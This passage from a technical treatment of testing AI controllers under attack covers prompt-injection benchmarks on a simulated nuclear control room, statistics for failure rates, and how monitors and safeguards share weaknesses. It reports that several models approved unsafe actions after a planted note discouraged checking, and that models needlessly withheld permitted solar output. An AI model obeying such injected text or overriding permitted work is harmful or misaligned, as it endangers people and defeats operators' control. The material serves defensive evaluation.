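The seed also doesn't control the language model's own randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 tasks, ten times in each of twelve configurations. The best and worst of the ten runs differed in overall score by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A controller's runs could diverge further, because each different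 action also changes the plant's state. The tester should therefore repeat both the clean and the attacked run several times from each start.

Repeated runs can't replace new starting states, because runs from one start tend to succeed or fail together. If each start has $m$ runs whose outcomes have correlation $r$, the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by $1 + (m-1)r$. With ten runs from each of 30 starts and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper handles related trials by resampling whole groups when calculating the uncertainty. Here, each group would be a starting state with all its repeats.

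### Keeping the final attacks unseen

A defence's results on the attacks used to tune it are weak evidence of how it handles new ones. NAAIMES recommends three separate sets of test items: a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the rest for the final result. For attack tests, the tester should keep each family of attacks within one set, so that rewordings of the same attack don't appear in both tuning and final testing.

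Choosing the attack with the highest measured success rate also inflates that rate. Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks 20 times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%. There is about a 90% chance that at least one attack will succeed in 5 or more of its 20 trials, an apparent rate of at least 25%. Running the chosen attack again from fresh starting states gives an unbiased estimate. If engineers change the controller because of this final test, the next version needs a new set of starting states for its own final test.

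### A simulated control room under attack

The most relevant large test of this kind is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), in which five language-model operators run a simulated nuclear power plant: a senior operator with final authority, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety advisor. All five use the same model in each run. The benchmark tests how the team responds, in closed loop, to hostile messages in its context. It doesn't test in-context learning of a control task, because the operators don't learn their jobs from demonstrations.

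The plant consists of 14 numbers, such as the coolant pressure and the temperature at the core's exit, which a fixed program updates at each clock tick. The program also tracks six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat from the core, and marks each as intact, degraded or lost. If any function is lost, the attack succeeds and the run ends. Other fixed rules classify every proposed action by its possible impact. High-impact actions need approval from a simulated human console, and some actions, such as disabling a safety system, are never allowed.

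The attacker has four channels for sending messages to the operators. It can pose as an outside body, a manager or a supplier, or speak through a compromised auxiliary agent. A session lasts up to ten turns. After each message, the attacker learns whether the message was blocked, which operators reacted, how many alarms are active and whether any safety function was disturbed. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote all the attacks.

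### Why the plant's state should decide

Many tests of language models use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded. *NRT-Bench* takes its headline result from the simulated plant instead, so how calmly or recklessly an operator talks doesn't by itself change the count.

Automated judges are least reliable on the replies they flag as harmful, which are the ones an attack test counts as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 chatbot replies, produced under attack, that one judge had flagged as harmful. Human raters agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample from this collection. Judges would look better on ordinary text, because the sample contains only replies that a judge had already flagged.

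Repeated attempts make a judge's errors more likely to produce a false success. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of harmless attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate relied on many attempts and came last after correction for the judge's errors.

A simulator records only the harms that someone programmed it to detect. In *NRT-Bench*, for example, an attack that leaves several safety functions degraded counts as failed.

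### Fresh attacks and replayed attacks

Lee, Choi and colleagues tested the same two models in two experiments, and the models ranked in opposite orders. In the first, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and adjusted them during the session. The researchers varied whether the plant started in normal operation or with a small coolant leak, whether ten guardrails were on, and whether the safety advisor was present. Across 574 valid sessions per model, GPT-5.4-mini's team lost a safety function in 23.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5's team in 37.5%. Both are small models that newer ones have since surpassed.

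In the second experiment, the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions, message by message, to four models. GPT-5.4-mini now failed in 11.4% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.7%.

Fresh attacks measure how well a model holds out against an attacker that can react to it. The result depends on the model, on how well this particular attacker exploits it, and on luck in what the attacker writes. Replaying recorded attacks removes that luck, since every model receives the same words. But a later message may answer something the new operators never said, so a conversation that gradually won the first team's trust can stop making sense. Replay should therefore usually understate the danger.

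The replayed sessions are also an unusual selection. Lee, Choi and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three attacker messages. Sessions end when a safety function is lost, and almost all losses came within the first three turns, so this rule would have removed the fastest successful attacks. They also dropped sessions to which a language-model judge had given a middling score, so the judge still had some influence on the result. One of the eight conditions dropped out entirely, the one in which GPT-5.4-mini did best, with a failure rate of 1.4% against 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving that condition out of the first experiment too would narrow the gap from 13.8 points to about 10, which is part of the explanation but isn't enough to reverse the order.

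Neither experiment measures the worst case. The first used one attacker that hadn't trained against its targets, unlike the adaptive attackers in the previous section, and the second used messages that couldn't adapt at all. The results also don't include a failure rate for the same teams without an attack. This matters most in the coolant-leak sessions, where the plant enters an emergency by itself and a poor team might fail even without an attack.

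The paper's text calls the 149 sessions the test split, but its appendix lists them as the training split and puts the test split at 43 sessions. Anyone who tunes a defence on the released training data and then reports results on "the 149" would be testing on the same attacks they used for tuning.

### Intervals for small counts

A failure rate from 149 sessions is an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate. For $k$ failures in $n$ independent trials, the definition in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) simplifies to

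$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2},$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with 13 failures in 149, the centre of the interval is 9.8% and the margin is 4.6 points.

| Model | Failures in 149 replayed sessions | Rate | 95% interval |
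|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 5.2–14.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 11.4% | 7.2–17.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 7.2–17.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 7.8–18.3% |

The best and worst models differ by five failures, and their intervals overlap for most of their length.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ with $\hat p = k/n$, is unreliable when failures are rare. GPT-5.4-mini's best condition had one failure in about 72 sessions. The simple formula gives a range of −1.3% to 4.1% for this result, while the Wilson range is 0.2% to 7.5%. With no failures, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that the controller never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that methods of this type usually understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few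 hundred items.

Both formulas assume independent trials, which is doubtful for the fresh attacks. In the first experiment, Lee, Choi and colleagues report Wilson intervals of 20.4% to 27.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and 33.7% to 41.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacks came from 36 combinations of strategy and aim, which seem to recur in all eight conditions, so each combination accounts for about 16 sessions. If outcomes within a combination had a correlation of 0.1, the 574 sessions would give only as much information as about 230 independent ones. The intervals would widen to roughly 19–30% and 31–44% but would still not overlap, so GPT-5.4-mini's advantage against this attacker looks real.

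### Comparing two models on the same sessions

When two models face the same sessions, the tester can do better than compare intervals. A session that defeats both models, or neither, doesn't help to rank them. McNemar's test uses only the sessions in which exactly one model fails. If the first model alone fails in $b$ sessions and the second alone in $c$, the statistic, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

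$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}.$$

A value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if the two models were equally likely to fail.

*NRT-Bench* doesn't print $b$ and $c$ for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but its other counts narrow them down. Only 4 of the 17 sessions that defeated GPT-5.4-mini also defeated another model, so the two models share between zero and four failures. If they share none, $b = 17$ and $c = 13$, and the statistic is 0.30. If they share four, $b = 13$ and $c = 9$, and the statistic is 0.41. Both are far below 3.84, so the replay doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 is the safer model. A split of about 21 to 9 would have been enough to show a difference. Software such as *evalci* (2026) uses an exact version of the test when the models differ on fewer than 25 sessions, but that wouldn't change the conclusion here.

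The tester would need roughly 2,000 sessions per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 11.4% and 8.7%. Replaying identical sessions barely reduces that number here because the two models rarely fail in the same sessions, so the correlation in Sharma's formula is close to zero.

### Failures that barely overlap

Fifty of the 149 sessions defeated at least one of the four models, and none defeated all four. The counts imply that 37 sessions defeated one model, 11 defeated two and 2 defeated three. Lee, Choi and colleagues conclude that the models have different weaknesses. They suggest that a panel of all four models, any of which could veto an action, would have stopped every attack, though they call this an upper bound.

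Chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern. If each model failed at its own rate in randomly chosen sessions, at least one model would fail in about 55 sessions, and all four would fail together in an expected 0.02 sessions. The results therefore can't distinguish models with different weaknesses from models that fail unpredictably. Each model played each session only once, and the same model might fail in different sessions the next time. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

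The remedy is to replay each session several times to each model. If Gemma fails a session nine times in ten and Qwen never does, the models differ in a way that a panel could use. Lee, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single seed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a significance test on single runs describes those runs and can't establish that the underlying methods differ.

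### The same guardrails with two models

The ten guardrails check, among other things, whether a message carries a valid signature, whether two operators have agreed to a serious action and whether the operator has cited a procedure. The table compares failure rates in the fresh-attack experiment with all ten off and all ten on.

| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini, off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, off → on |
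|---|---|---|
| Normal start, advisor present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal start, no advisor | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, advisor present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, no advisor | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| All conditions | 27.1% → 20.2% | 36.4% → 38.5% |

The guardrails lowered GPT-5.4-mini's overall failure rate by 6.9 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 2.1 points. Even if all the sessions were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 2.1-point rise is no evidence that guardrails harm Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first row, GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 13 failures to 1 is too large to be luck, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from 24 to 31 could be.

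Lee, Choi and colleagues write that the direction of the guardrails' effect depends on the model and not on the configuration, but their figures show it changing within each model. Without the advisor, GPT-5.4-mini had more failures with the guardrails during a leak, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had fewer with them in normal operation. With about 72 sessions per cell, much of this may be noise.

They offer two explanations for the contrast in the first row. In the logs, Claude Haiku 4.5 often approved impostors' requests when it served as safety advisor, whereas GPT-5.4-mini tended to veto them. This first explanation is plausible, since an advisor built on the same model as the operators will probably share their errors. They also suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more of its harmful decisions as ordinary prose, which the guardrails can't classify. But every change to the plant has to pass through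 the action classifier, and they don't explain how unclassified prose could cause a loss.

### No failures in 300 trials

A perfect record also needs an upper limit. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

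By the rule of three, after 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If each trial was an hour of normal operation, a controller with that record could fail about 88 times in a year of continuous use. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%.

The tester can also use the rule to plan the number of trials. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no failures. In the wheat simulation of Kaushik and colleagues, that would mean 3,000 seasons and about 2.9 million model calls. Showing very low failure rates this way is impractical, so the operator needs other evidence for them, such as a hard limit on what the controller can command.

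The tester must set the number of trials beforehand and report every one. A controller that fails 1% of the time takes about 1,900 trials on average to produce 300 successes in a row. A tester who keeps going until such a run appears, and reports only that run, can certify an unreliable controller.

### How closely the simulator matches the plant

More trials narrow the interval around the simulator's failure rate, but the real plant's rate may differ. The simulated plant in *NRT-Bench* is deliberately abstract. Each alarm depends on a single variable, and a few fixed rules stand in for the human who approves actions. Lee, Choi and colleagues say their results concern how operator teams coordinate under attack rather than reactor physics, so the 11.4% isn't an estimate for a real reactor run by the same model.

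For a real controller, the tester can feed recorded plant commands into the simulator and compare its predictions with what the plant did. This comparison matters most near the hazard limit, where ordinary records are scarce. Suppose a vessel has a limit of 80 °C and the simulator sometimes predicts temperatures up to 2 °C too low. A run that peaks at 79 °C in the simulator could exceed the limit in the plant, so the tester should report the number of runs that pass 78 °C as well as the number that pass 80 °C.

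Simulator errors matter more in an attack search, because a search that rewards harm will also find attacks whose harm the simulator exaggerates. Rerunning the most harmful attacks on a more detailed simulator, or on real hardware with nothing dangerous attached, exposes those cases. The opposite error is harder to find, because the search discards attacks that wrongly appear harmless in the simulator. Some of the discarded attacks should therefore be rerun too.

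The model may also behave differently if its input suggests that the plant is simulated. NAAIMES warns that hints of testing can change a model's behaviour even when its output doesn't mention them. A stream of only suspicious messages is such a hint, so the trials should include the routine messages that operators get all day.

### Why the rate is not a probability of accident

In the fresh-attack experiment, GPT-5.4-mini failed in 37.8% of sessions in which the attacker impersonated someone with authority, but in only 9.0% of those in which the attacker tried to extract hidden instructions. The overall failure rate of 23.7% is an average over four strategies used equally often, so it depends on that mix. With impersonation alone, the same model and plant would have given 37.8%. The equal shares were a design choice in the benchmark, and there is no record of real attacks on such control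 rooms from which to set more realistic ones.

Real attackers can also try again after a failure. GPT-5.4-mini's Wilson interval of 7.2% to 17.5% on the replayed sessions doesn't account for this. It reflects only the chance variation from drawing these 149 sessions from a larger set of similar ones.

The expected number of accidents in a year of service is closer to a product:

$$\text{attempts per year} \times P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{loss of safety} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{loss of safety}).$$

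The trials estimate only the third factor, and only for the attackers and conditions tested. The first factor depends on who wants to harm the plant, the second on the plant's network and staff, and the last on the equipment that takes over when the controller fails. Two plants with the same controller and test results could differ a thousandfold in expected accidents if one accepts messages from the internet and the other only from a locked room.

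## Testing safeguards together with the model

A dangerous command does no harm if something stops it before it reaches the equipment. In many designs, a program checks each command, a simpler controller takes over if a check fails, and a person approves the most serious actions. Attacking the model alone measures how often it issues dangerous commands, but not how often those commands reach the equipment. To measure that, the tester has to attack the model and its safeguards together, because one false reading can mislead the model, the check, the fallback controller and the person at the same time.

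### Why a second check may add little

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the LHC particle collider, separates two ways in which a pair of safeguards can fail together:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2.$$

Here $q_{cc}$ is the probability that a single cause makes both fail, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their separate failure probabilities when no such cause is present. If each fails once in 100 demands and they share no cause, both fail together once in 10,000. A shared cause that occurs once in 1,000 demands raises this to about 11 in 10,000.

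An attacker can deliberately cause the model and its safeguard to fail together. In the three-sensor drone case, the captured sensor Z misled both schedulers, so switching to the fixed rule as a fallback would not help the operator during that attack.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all read the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three reviewers that approved actions by majority vote. When the shared evidence was false, three copies of one model approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of cases, and three different models did so in 96.8%. Separate sources of evidence cut the rate to 6.7%. The reviewers were programmed stand-ins, not real models, so the figures only illustrate the argument. The panel of four models that Lee, Choi and colleagues suggested for their control room may have the same weakness, since all four would read the same messages.

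More computing can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose a tank has a limit of 80 °C and two thermometers, which read 76 °C and 84 °C. If an attacker may control either one, a monitor that reads only these two can't tell whether the tank is too hot. It must sometimes shut down a safe tank or leave an unsafe one running. With a third thermometer, the monitor can tell, as long as the attacker controls only one of the three.

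*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves the general rule for a monitor that decides when to switch from a learned controller to a verified fallback. With noise-free measurements, the monitor can withstand $q$ corrupted channels only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after removing any $2q$ channels. Trusted channels relax this condition. In the paper's mobile-network example, three counters that the attacker couldn't influence raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could withstand from two to six.

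Signing the data doesn't remove the problem. Al-Eryani points out that an attacker can use a phone to create a poor connection and report it truthfully, so every signature is valid and the network still reacts to conditions the attacker arranged.

A person who approves the model's actions from the same screen depends on the same data as the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, but also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. People also tend to accept automated suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra effort. A test of human approval should therefore use real operators with a normal workload and record what they saw.

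### A perfect score from a shared model

The tester can make the same mistake as the designer. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a gate that simulates each command on a model of a small power grid and releases it only if every line and generator stays within its limits. In the test, a random program supplied the commands instead of a language model. Of 500 commands under attack, 421 were unsafe. A check of the commands' format released all 421, a filter for suspicious text released 210, and the gate released none.

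The gate and the scoring used the same grid model, so any command the gate approved was scored as safe. Rafy acknowledges this and also tested the gate when the true grid differed from the model. With loads up to 20% away from their measured values, the gate approved 5.6% of unsafe commands. With line ratings 20% lower than in the model, it approved 30.1%.

### A grid study with a hidden true state

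In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, published in November, Qianxue Xia avoided this problem by simulating the grid twice. One simulation represented the true grid and determined whether an action was safe. The safeguards could observe it only through measurements. The other simulation was the operator's model, built from records.

The grid was a standard test network with 123 buses, or connection points, to which Xia added 26 solar installations. Each request was to let a few of these installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request was unsafe if it would push the true voltage anywhere on the grid above 1.05 times its nominal value. All 1,654 requests were close to that limit, so the error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary operation.

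The attacker falsified the power and voltage that the solar units reported through a cloud service. The attacker knew the operator's model and measurements but couldn't alter the substation's instruments or customers' smart meters. The bad-data check described earlier works poorly here because there is little other evidence of what a solar unit is doing, so the estimate follows the false report and almost no disagreement remains between them.

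The table compares the safeguards. Each one after the first adds something to the ordinary physics check.

| Safeguard | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Physics check with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| Voltage limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Voltage limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Solar telemetry read a second time | 94% | 3% |
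| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters used to recalculate the voltage | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculation plus a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The attack figures come from 147 unsafe requests, so the 95% interval for the last safeguard is 1.3% to 7.3%. Before the attack, the ordinary physics check would have rejected 99% of these requests.

The contrast between the two uses of smart meters is easiest to see in a constructed case. The false data put the voltage at 1.037, and the model predicts that the request will raise it by 0.012. The physics check gets 1.049 and approves. A smart meter reads 1.041. The gap of 0.004 is little more than the meter's typical error of 0.003, so a test for disagreement raises no alarm. But if the safeguard starts from the meter reading, it gets 1.053 and rejects the request. In general, it approves only if

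$$\text{meter reading} + \text{predicted rise} \le 1.05$$

at each of four meters. The safeguard picks the meters where the request should raise the voltage most. When it picked those with the highest estimated voltage instead, the attacker could steer the choice, and unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

Xia also fed the four readings into the program that estimates the grid's state. With both methods tuned to reject about 10% of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct calculation. The false solar data outweighed the meter readings, which moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back to the true state. Giving solar telemetry much less weight reduced the share of unsafe requests the estimator approved to about 10%, but an operator would have to know in advance which channel to distrust.

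### Attacks fitted to the safeguard

These attacks targeted the ordinary physics check. Xia next let the attacker choose the best of 18 attacks for each safeguard and tested the choices on 143 new unsafe requests. This exposed a flaw in the independent check, which took the starting voltage from smart meters but calculated the voltage rise partly from the solar units' reports of their output. False reports made the rise look too small, and 87% of the unsafe requests got through.

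The repaired check calculated the rise from the export limits that the operator had set. This did not worsen normal operation. The attack fitted to the repaired check got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimator that used the same meters. The attack chosen for the ordinary physics check got 11% past the repaired check on these new requests, so the original figure of 3.1% was too low. Most of the requests that got through were only slightly unsafe. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the fitted attack succeeded in 1.7% of trials.

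The attacker chose from a fixed pool, so a better search might still find another route. The episode also shows why testers should trace every input to the safeguard's calculation back to its source, including inputs that seem to belong to the plant model.

Whether safeguards are independent also depends on what has gone wrong. In some runs nobody attacked the grid, but its records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the three phases that carry the current. The physics check approved 42% of unsafe requests in these runs. The smart meters reduced this only to 28%, because their phase labels came from the same records. The trial step, which applies part of the request and compares the actual change in voltage with the predicted one, reduced it to 12%. That step had been useless against false telemetry, but a tester who dropped it after seeing the attack results would have removed the better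 protection against wrong records.

### What a stricter check costs

Lowering the voltage limit is the simplest way to allow for bad data, and the grid results show what it costs. Let $u$ be the share of unsafe requests that a safeguard approves and $f$ the share of safe requests that it rejects. If a share $p$ of requests is unsafe and under attack, and the rest are safe, the expected cost per request is

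$$p\,u\,c_u + (1-p)\,f\,c_f,$$

where $c_u$ is the cost of an unsafe approval and $c_f$ the cost of a false rejection.

Compared with the ordinary check, lowering the limit by 0.5% reduces $u$ by 24 percentage points and raises $f$ by 48. If one near-limit request in 1,000 is unsafe and under attack, an unsafe approval must be at least about 2,000 times as harmful as a false rejection for the lower limit to be worthwhile. The independent check reduces $u$ by 92 points and raises $f$ by 19, so the required ratio is about 200. It rises to about 250 if the fitted attack gets 20% of unsafe requests through.

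Lowering the limit by 1% is worse than refusing all of these requests, because it rejects every safe one and still approves 22% of the unsafe ones. An attacker who knows the margin can also aim below the lowered limit.

Better evidence can reduce both unsafe approvals and false rejections. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, unsafe approvals fell from 4.0% to 1.4% and false rejections from 36% to 9%. Going from one meter to sixteen of the same quality cut unsafe approvals from 19% to 0.2% but raised false rejections from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to push a reading past the limit.

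CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false alarms with how often real events occur. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a false-rejection rate of 22% would produce more than 200 false alarms for every attack, and the reviewer might soon approve requests by habit. The operator can reduce the reviewer's load by using the independent check only near the limit. The check rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away.

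### Language models that check their own evidence

Xia then gave the requests to three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each language model could run the physics model, read smart meters and try part of a request before deciding. The language models weren't learning a control task from demonstrations, so the trials show how a model handles false evidence, which is only part of what an in-context controller does.

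The models did not fail as the physics check did, although Xia had expected them to because their tools showed the same false data. They read smart meters without being told to in 89% to 100% of runs, noticed higher voltages than the estimate gave, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. Under false data alone, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. A simple script that relied on the estimate carried out all 174.

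The paper calculates an upper limit of 2.1% on the models' failure rate by treating the 174 trials as independent. But the trials used only 29 different requests, each given to three models under two versions of the attack. If a request that makes one model fail tends to make the others fail too, the true limit could be closer to 10%.

The models' checking was also easy to disrupt. When the request data included a note that discouraged verification, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none where the grid model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. The independent check blocked all three approvals when Xia applied it to the same decisions.

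Caution also led the models to hold back solar power in safe cases without an attack. They carried out only 68% to 76% of the requested increase, mostly by approving part of it. The script that trusted the estimate carried out 96% with the independent check in place. A test that counted only violations would not have measured the models' shortfall.

Another experiment separated whether the models chose to use the independent check from how well the check worked. Haiku and Sonnet could now call the check as a tool. In half of the runs using it was optional, and in the other half the grid carried out only actions that the check had cleared. The table shows how many of the 164 unsafe requests in each row ended in a violation.

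| Controller | Check voluntary | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never calls the check | 72 | 0 |

The small increases for Haiku and Sonnet are within chance. The requirement didn't help them because they already used the check in 93% and 100% of voluntary runs, and the 23 actions taken without its clearance caused no violations. Almost all the violations came from actions that the check had wrongly cleared, mostly because of wrong phase labels, and requiring the check doesn't correct its errors.

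The script never asked for clearance, so the grid carried out none of its actions, safe or unsafe. A controller whose context an attacker has poisoned might also stop asking, so the operator should keep the clearance requirement even if it seems unnecessary with a cooperative model. The tester should include a controller that never asks, because otherwise the safeguard will have few unsafe actions to block. In the trials without a required check, the models' own decisions caused only eight violations in 330 unsafe requests, too few to measure how well a gate would stop them. The guardrails in the simulated control room also seemed to help one model and not another, so a safeguard needs testing both by itself and with each model that will use it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also calls for individual and integrated tests, because a shared failure can compromise several safeguards at once.

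Xia tested one family of language models on one network, with single decisions rather than a continuous run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the models' checks. Smart-meter readings take minutes to arrive, which is acceptable for releasing solar power but far too slow for steering a drone.

### Defences that act through the context

An operator can also try to make the model itself harder to mislead. With an in-context model, the operator can do this without retraining, by changing the examples in the context. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced rows in the context with adversarially altered versions that kept their correct labels, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds.

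The defence was tested on TabPFN and TabICL against an attacker who could see the model's weights and context but alter only the row being classified. For a controller, this would correspond to falsifying the query state. The table shows the share of cases in the attacked class that each model still classified correctly, and how much the defence reduced overall accuracy when there was no attack.

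| Task and model | No defence, clean → attacked | With defence, clean → attacked | Change in overall clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFN | 59.7% → 9.0% | 60.4% → 41.2% | −0.6 points |
| Loans, TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 60.3% → 39.6% | −0.1 |
| Web addresses, TabPFN | 97.1% → 25.2% | 96.2% → 69.4% | −1.1 |
| Web addresses, TabICL | 96.7% → 20.2% | 97.3% → 75.6% | −0.7 |
| Intensive care, TabPFN | 70.7% → 30.8% | 70.7% → 51.5% | −0.4 |
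| Intensive care, TabICL | 75.5% → 30.5% | 76.2% → 54.7% | −2.1 |

The defence recovered between 52% and 72% of the performance lost to the attack, with a small drawback. Adversarial training, which changes the weights instead, helped these models much less. On the loan task, it raised TabPFN's result under attack from 9.0% to only 12.0%.

The gain depends on the attack used to build the defence. With a context built using a weaker attack, TabPFN classified 94.7% of web addresses correctly under that attack but only 25.9% under the stronger one, almost the same as with no defence. Testing with only the weaker attack would have made the defence look effective.

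Djilani and colleagues left poisoning to later work and assumed that nobody had tampered with the context. This is a serious gap for a controller, because an attacker who can write to the context could replace the protective rows. A sliding window would also push those rows out within minutes unless the software reserved space for them.

Correct records can protect against some poisoning. In the study of planted copies, Alparslan found that one correctly labelled copy of a row corrected 79% of TabICL's mistakes on such rows and 84% of TabPFN's. An operator can't supply the right answer for every situation, but could keep verified records of the most dangerous ones permanently in the context. This hasn't been tested for states that are similar rather than identical to the records.

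Searching the context for exact duplicates of the query has a drawback too, because it can raise false alarms. Alparslan found that it did so for about 2% of rows when there was no attack. For a heater controller that decides once a minute, that would mean about 29 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be higher, because a room at a steady temperature produces the same readings repeatedly.

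### What a test report should state

Another team can judge a result only if it knows what the tester attacked, what counted as harm and which evidence each safeguard used. The table lists the minimum information needed to judge a test of an in-context controller with safeguards.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The physical limit, and the source of the true state used for scoring |
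| System | Versions of the model, the context software and the safeguards; all settings; the fallback; who approves actions and what they see |
| Context | Its length, where each part comes from, and how the software selects and removes records |
| Attacker | Channels, budget, knowledge, practice attempts, and which safeguards the attack was fitted to |
| Evidence | Every input to each safeguard, who can change it, and which inputs the controller also uses |
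| Comparison runs | No attack, random corruption of equal size, a fixed-rule controller, and each safeguard alone and removed |
| Results | Unsafe approvals, false rejections and useful work, with counts, distinct starting states and intervals |
| Severity and time | How far and how long the system exceeded its limit; response times of the model, the checks and the fallback |
| Exclusions | Failed runs, dropped cases, and conditions the test didn't cover |

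Testers should compare optimised changes with random ones at every size they try. When Nassiri and colleagues altered the rows that TabICL had to classify, small optimised changes fooled it 35 percentage points more often than random changes of the same size. With the largest changes, the difference was less than one point.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026), which proposes ways to measure such systems, calls for safeguard evaluations to include the assumptions behind any proof, records of when the monitor acted, results from deliberately injected violations, and response times. The injected violations matter most when the controller behaves well, because without them the monitor may never have to act, and the test would then give no evidence about whether it works.

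The report should also say what the tester expected before seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, has testers report which findings would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered these in advance. In the grid study, Xia predicted that at least 90% of the fitted attacks would shift the predicted voltage rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did. Comparing the two figures shows readers that the repaired check was easier to influence than its designer had thought.

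To repeat a test, another team needs the random seeds, the starting states, the scoring code and the saved context from every step. The attack files are riskier to share. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that publishing some details of dangerous tests could help people misuse a system. For a controller in service, the tester can publish the attacker's access, budget and effect, and give the attack files only to the operator and an authorised second team. That team should rerun a sample of the attacks, including some that failed, before anyone relies on the published rates.
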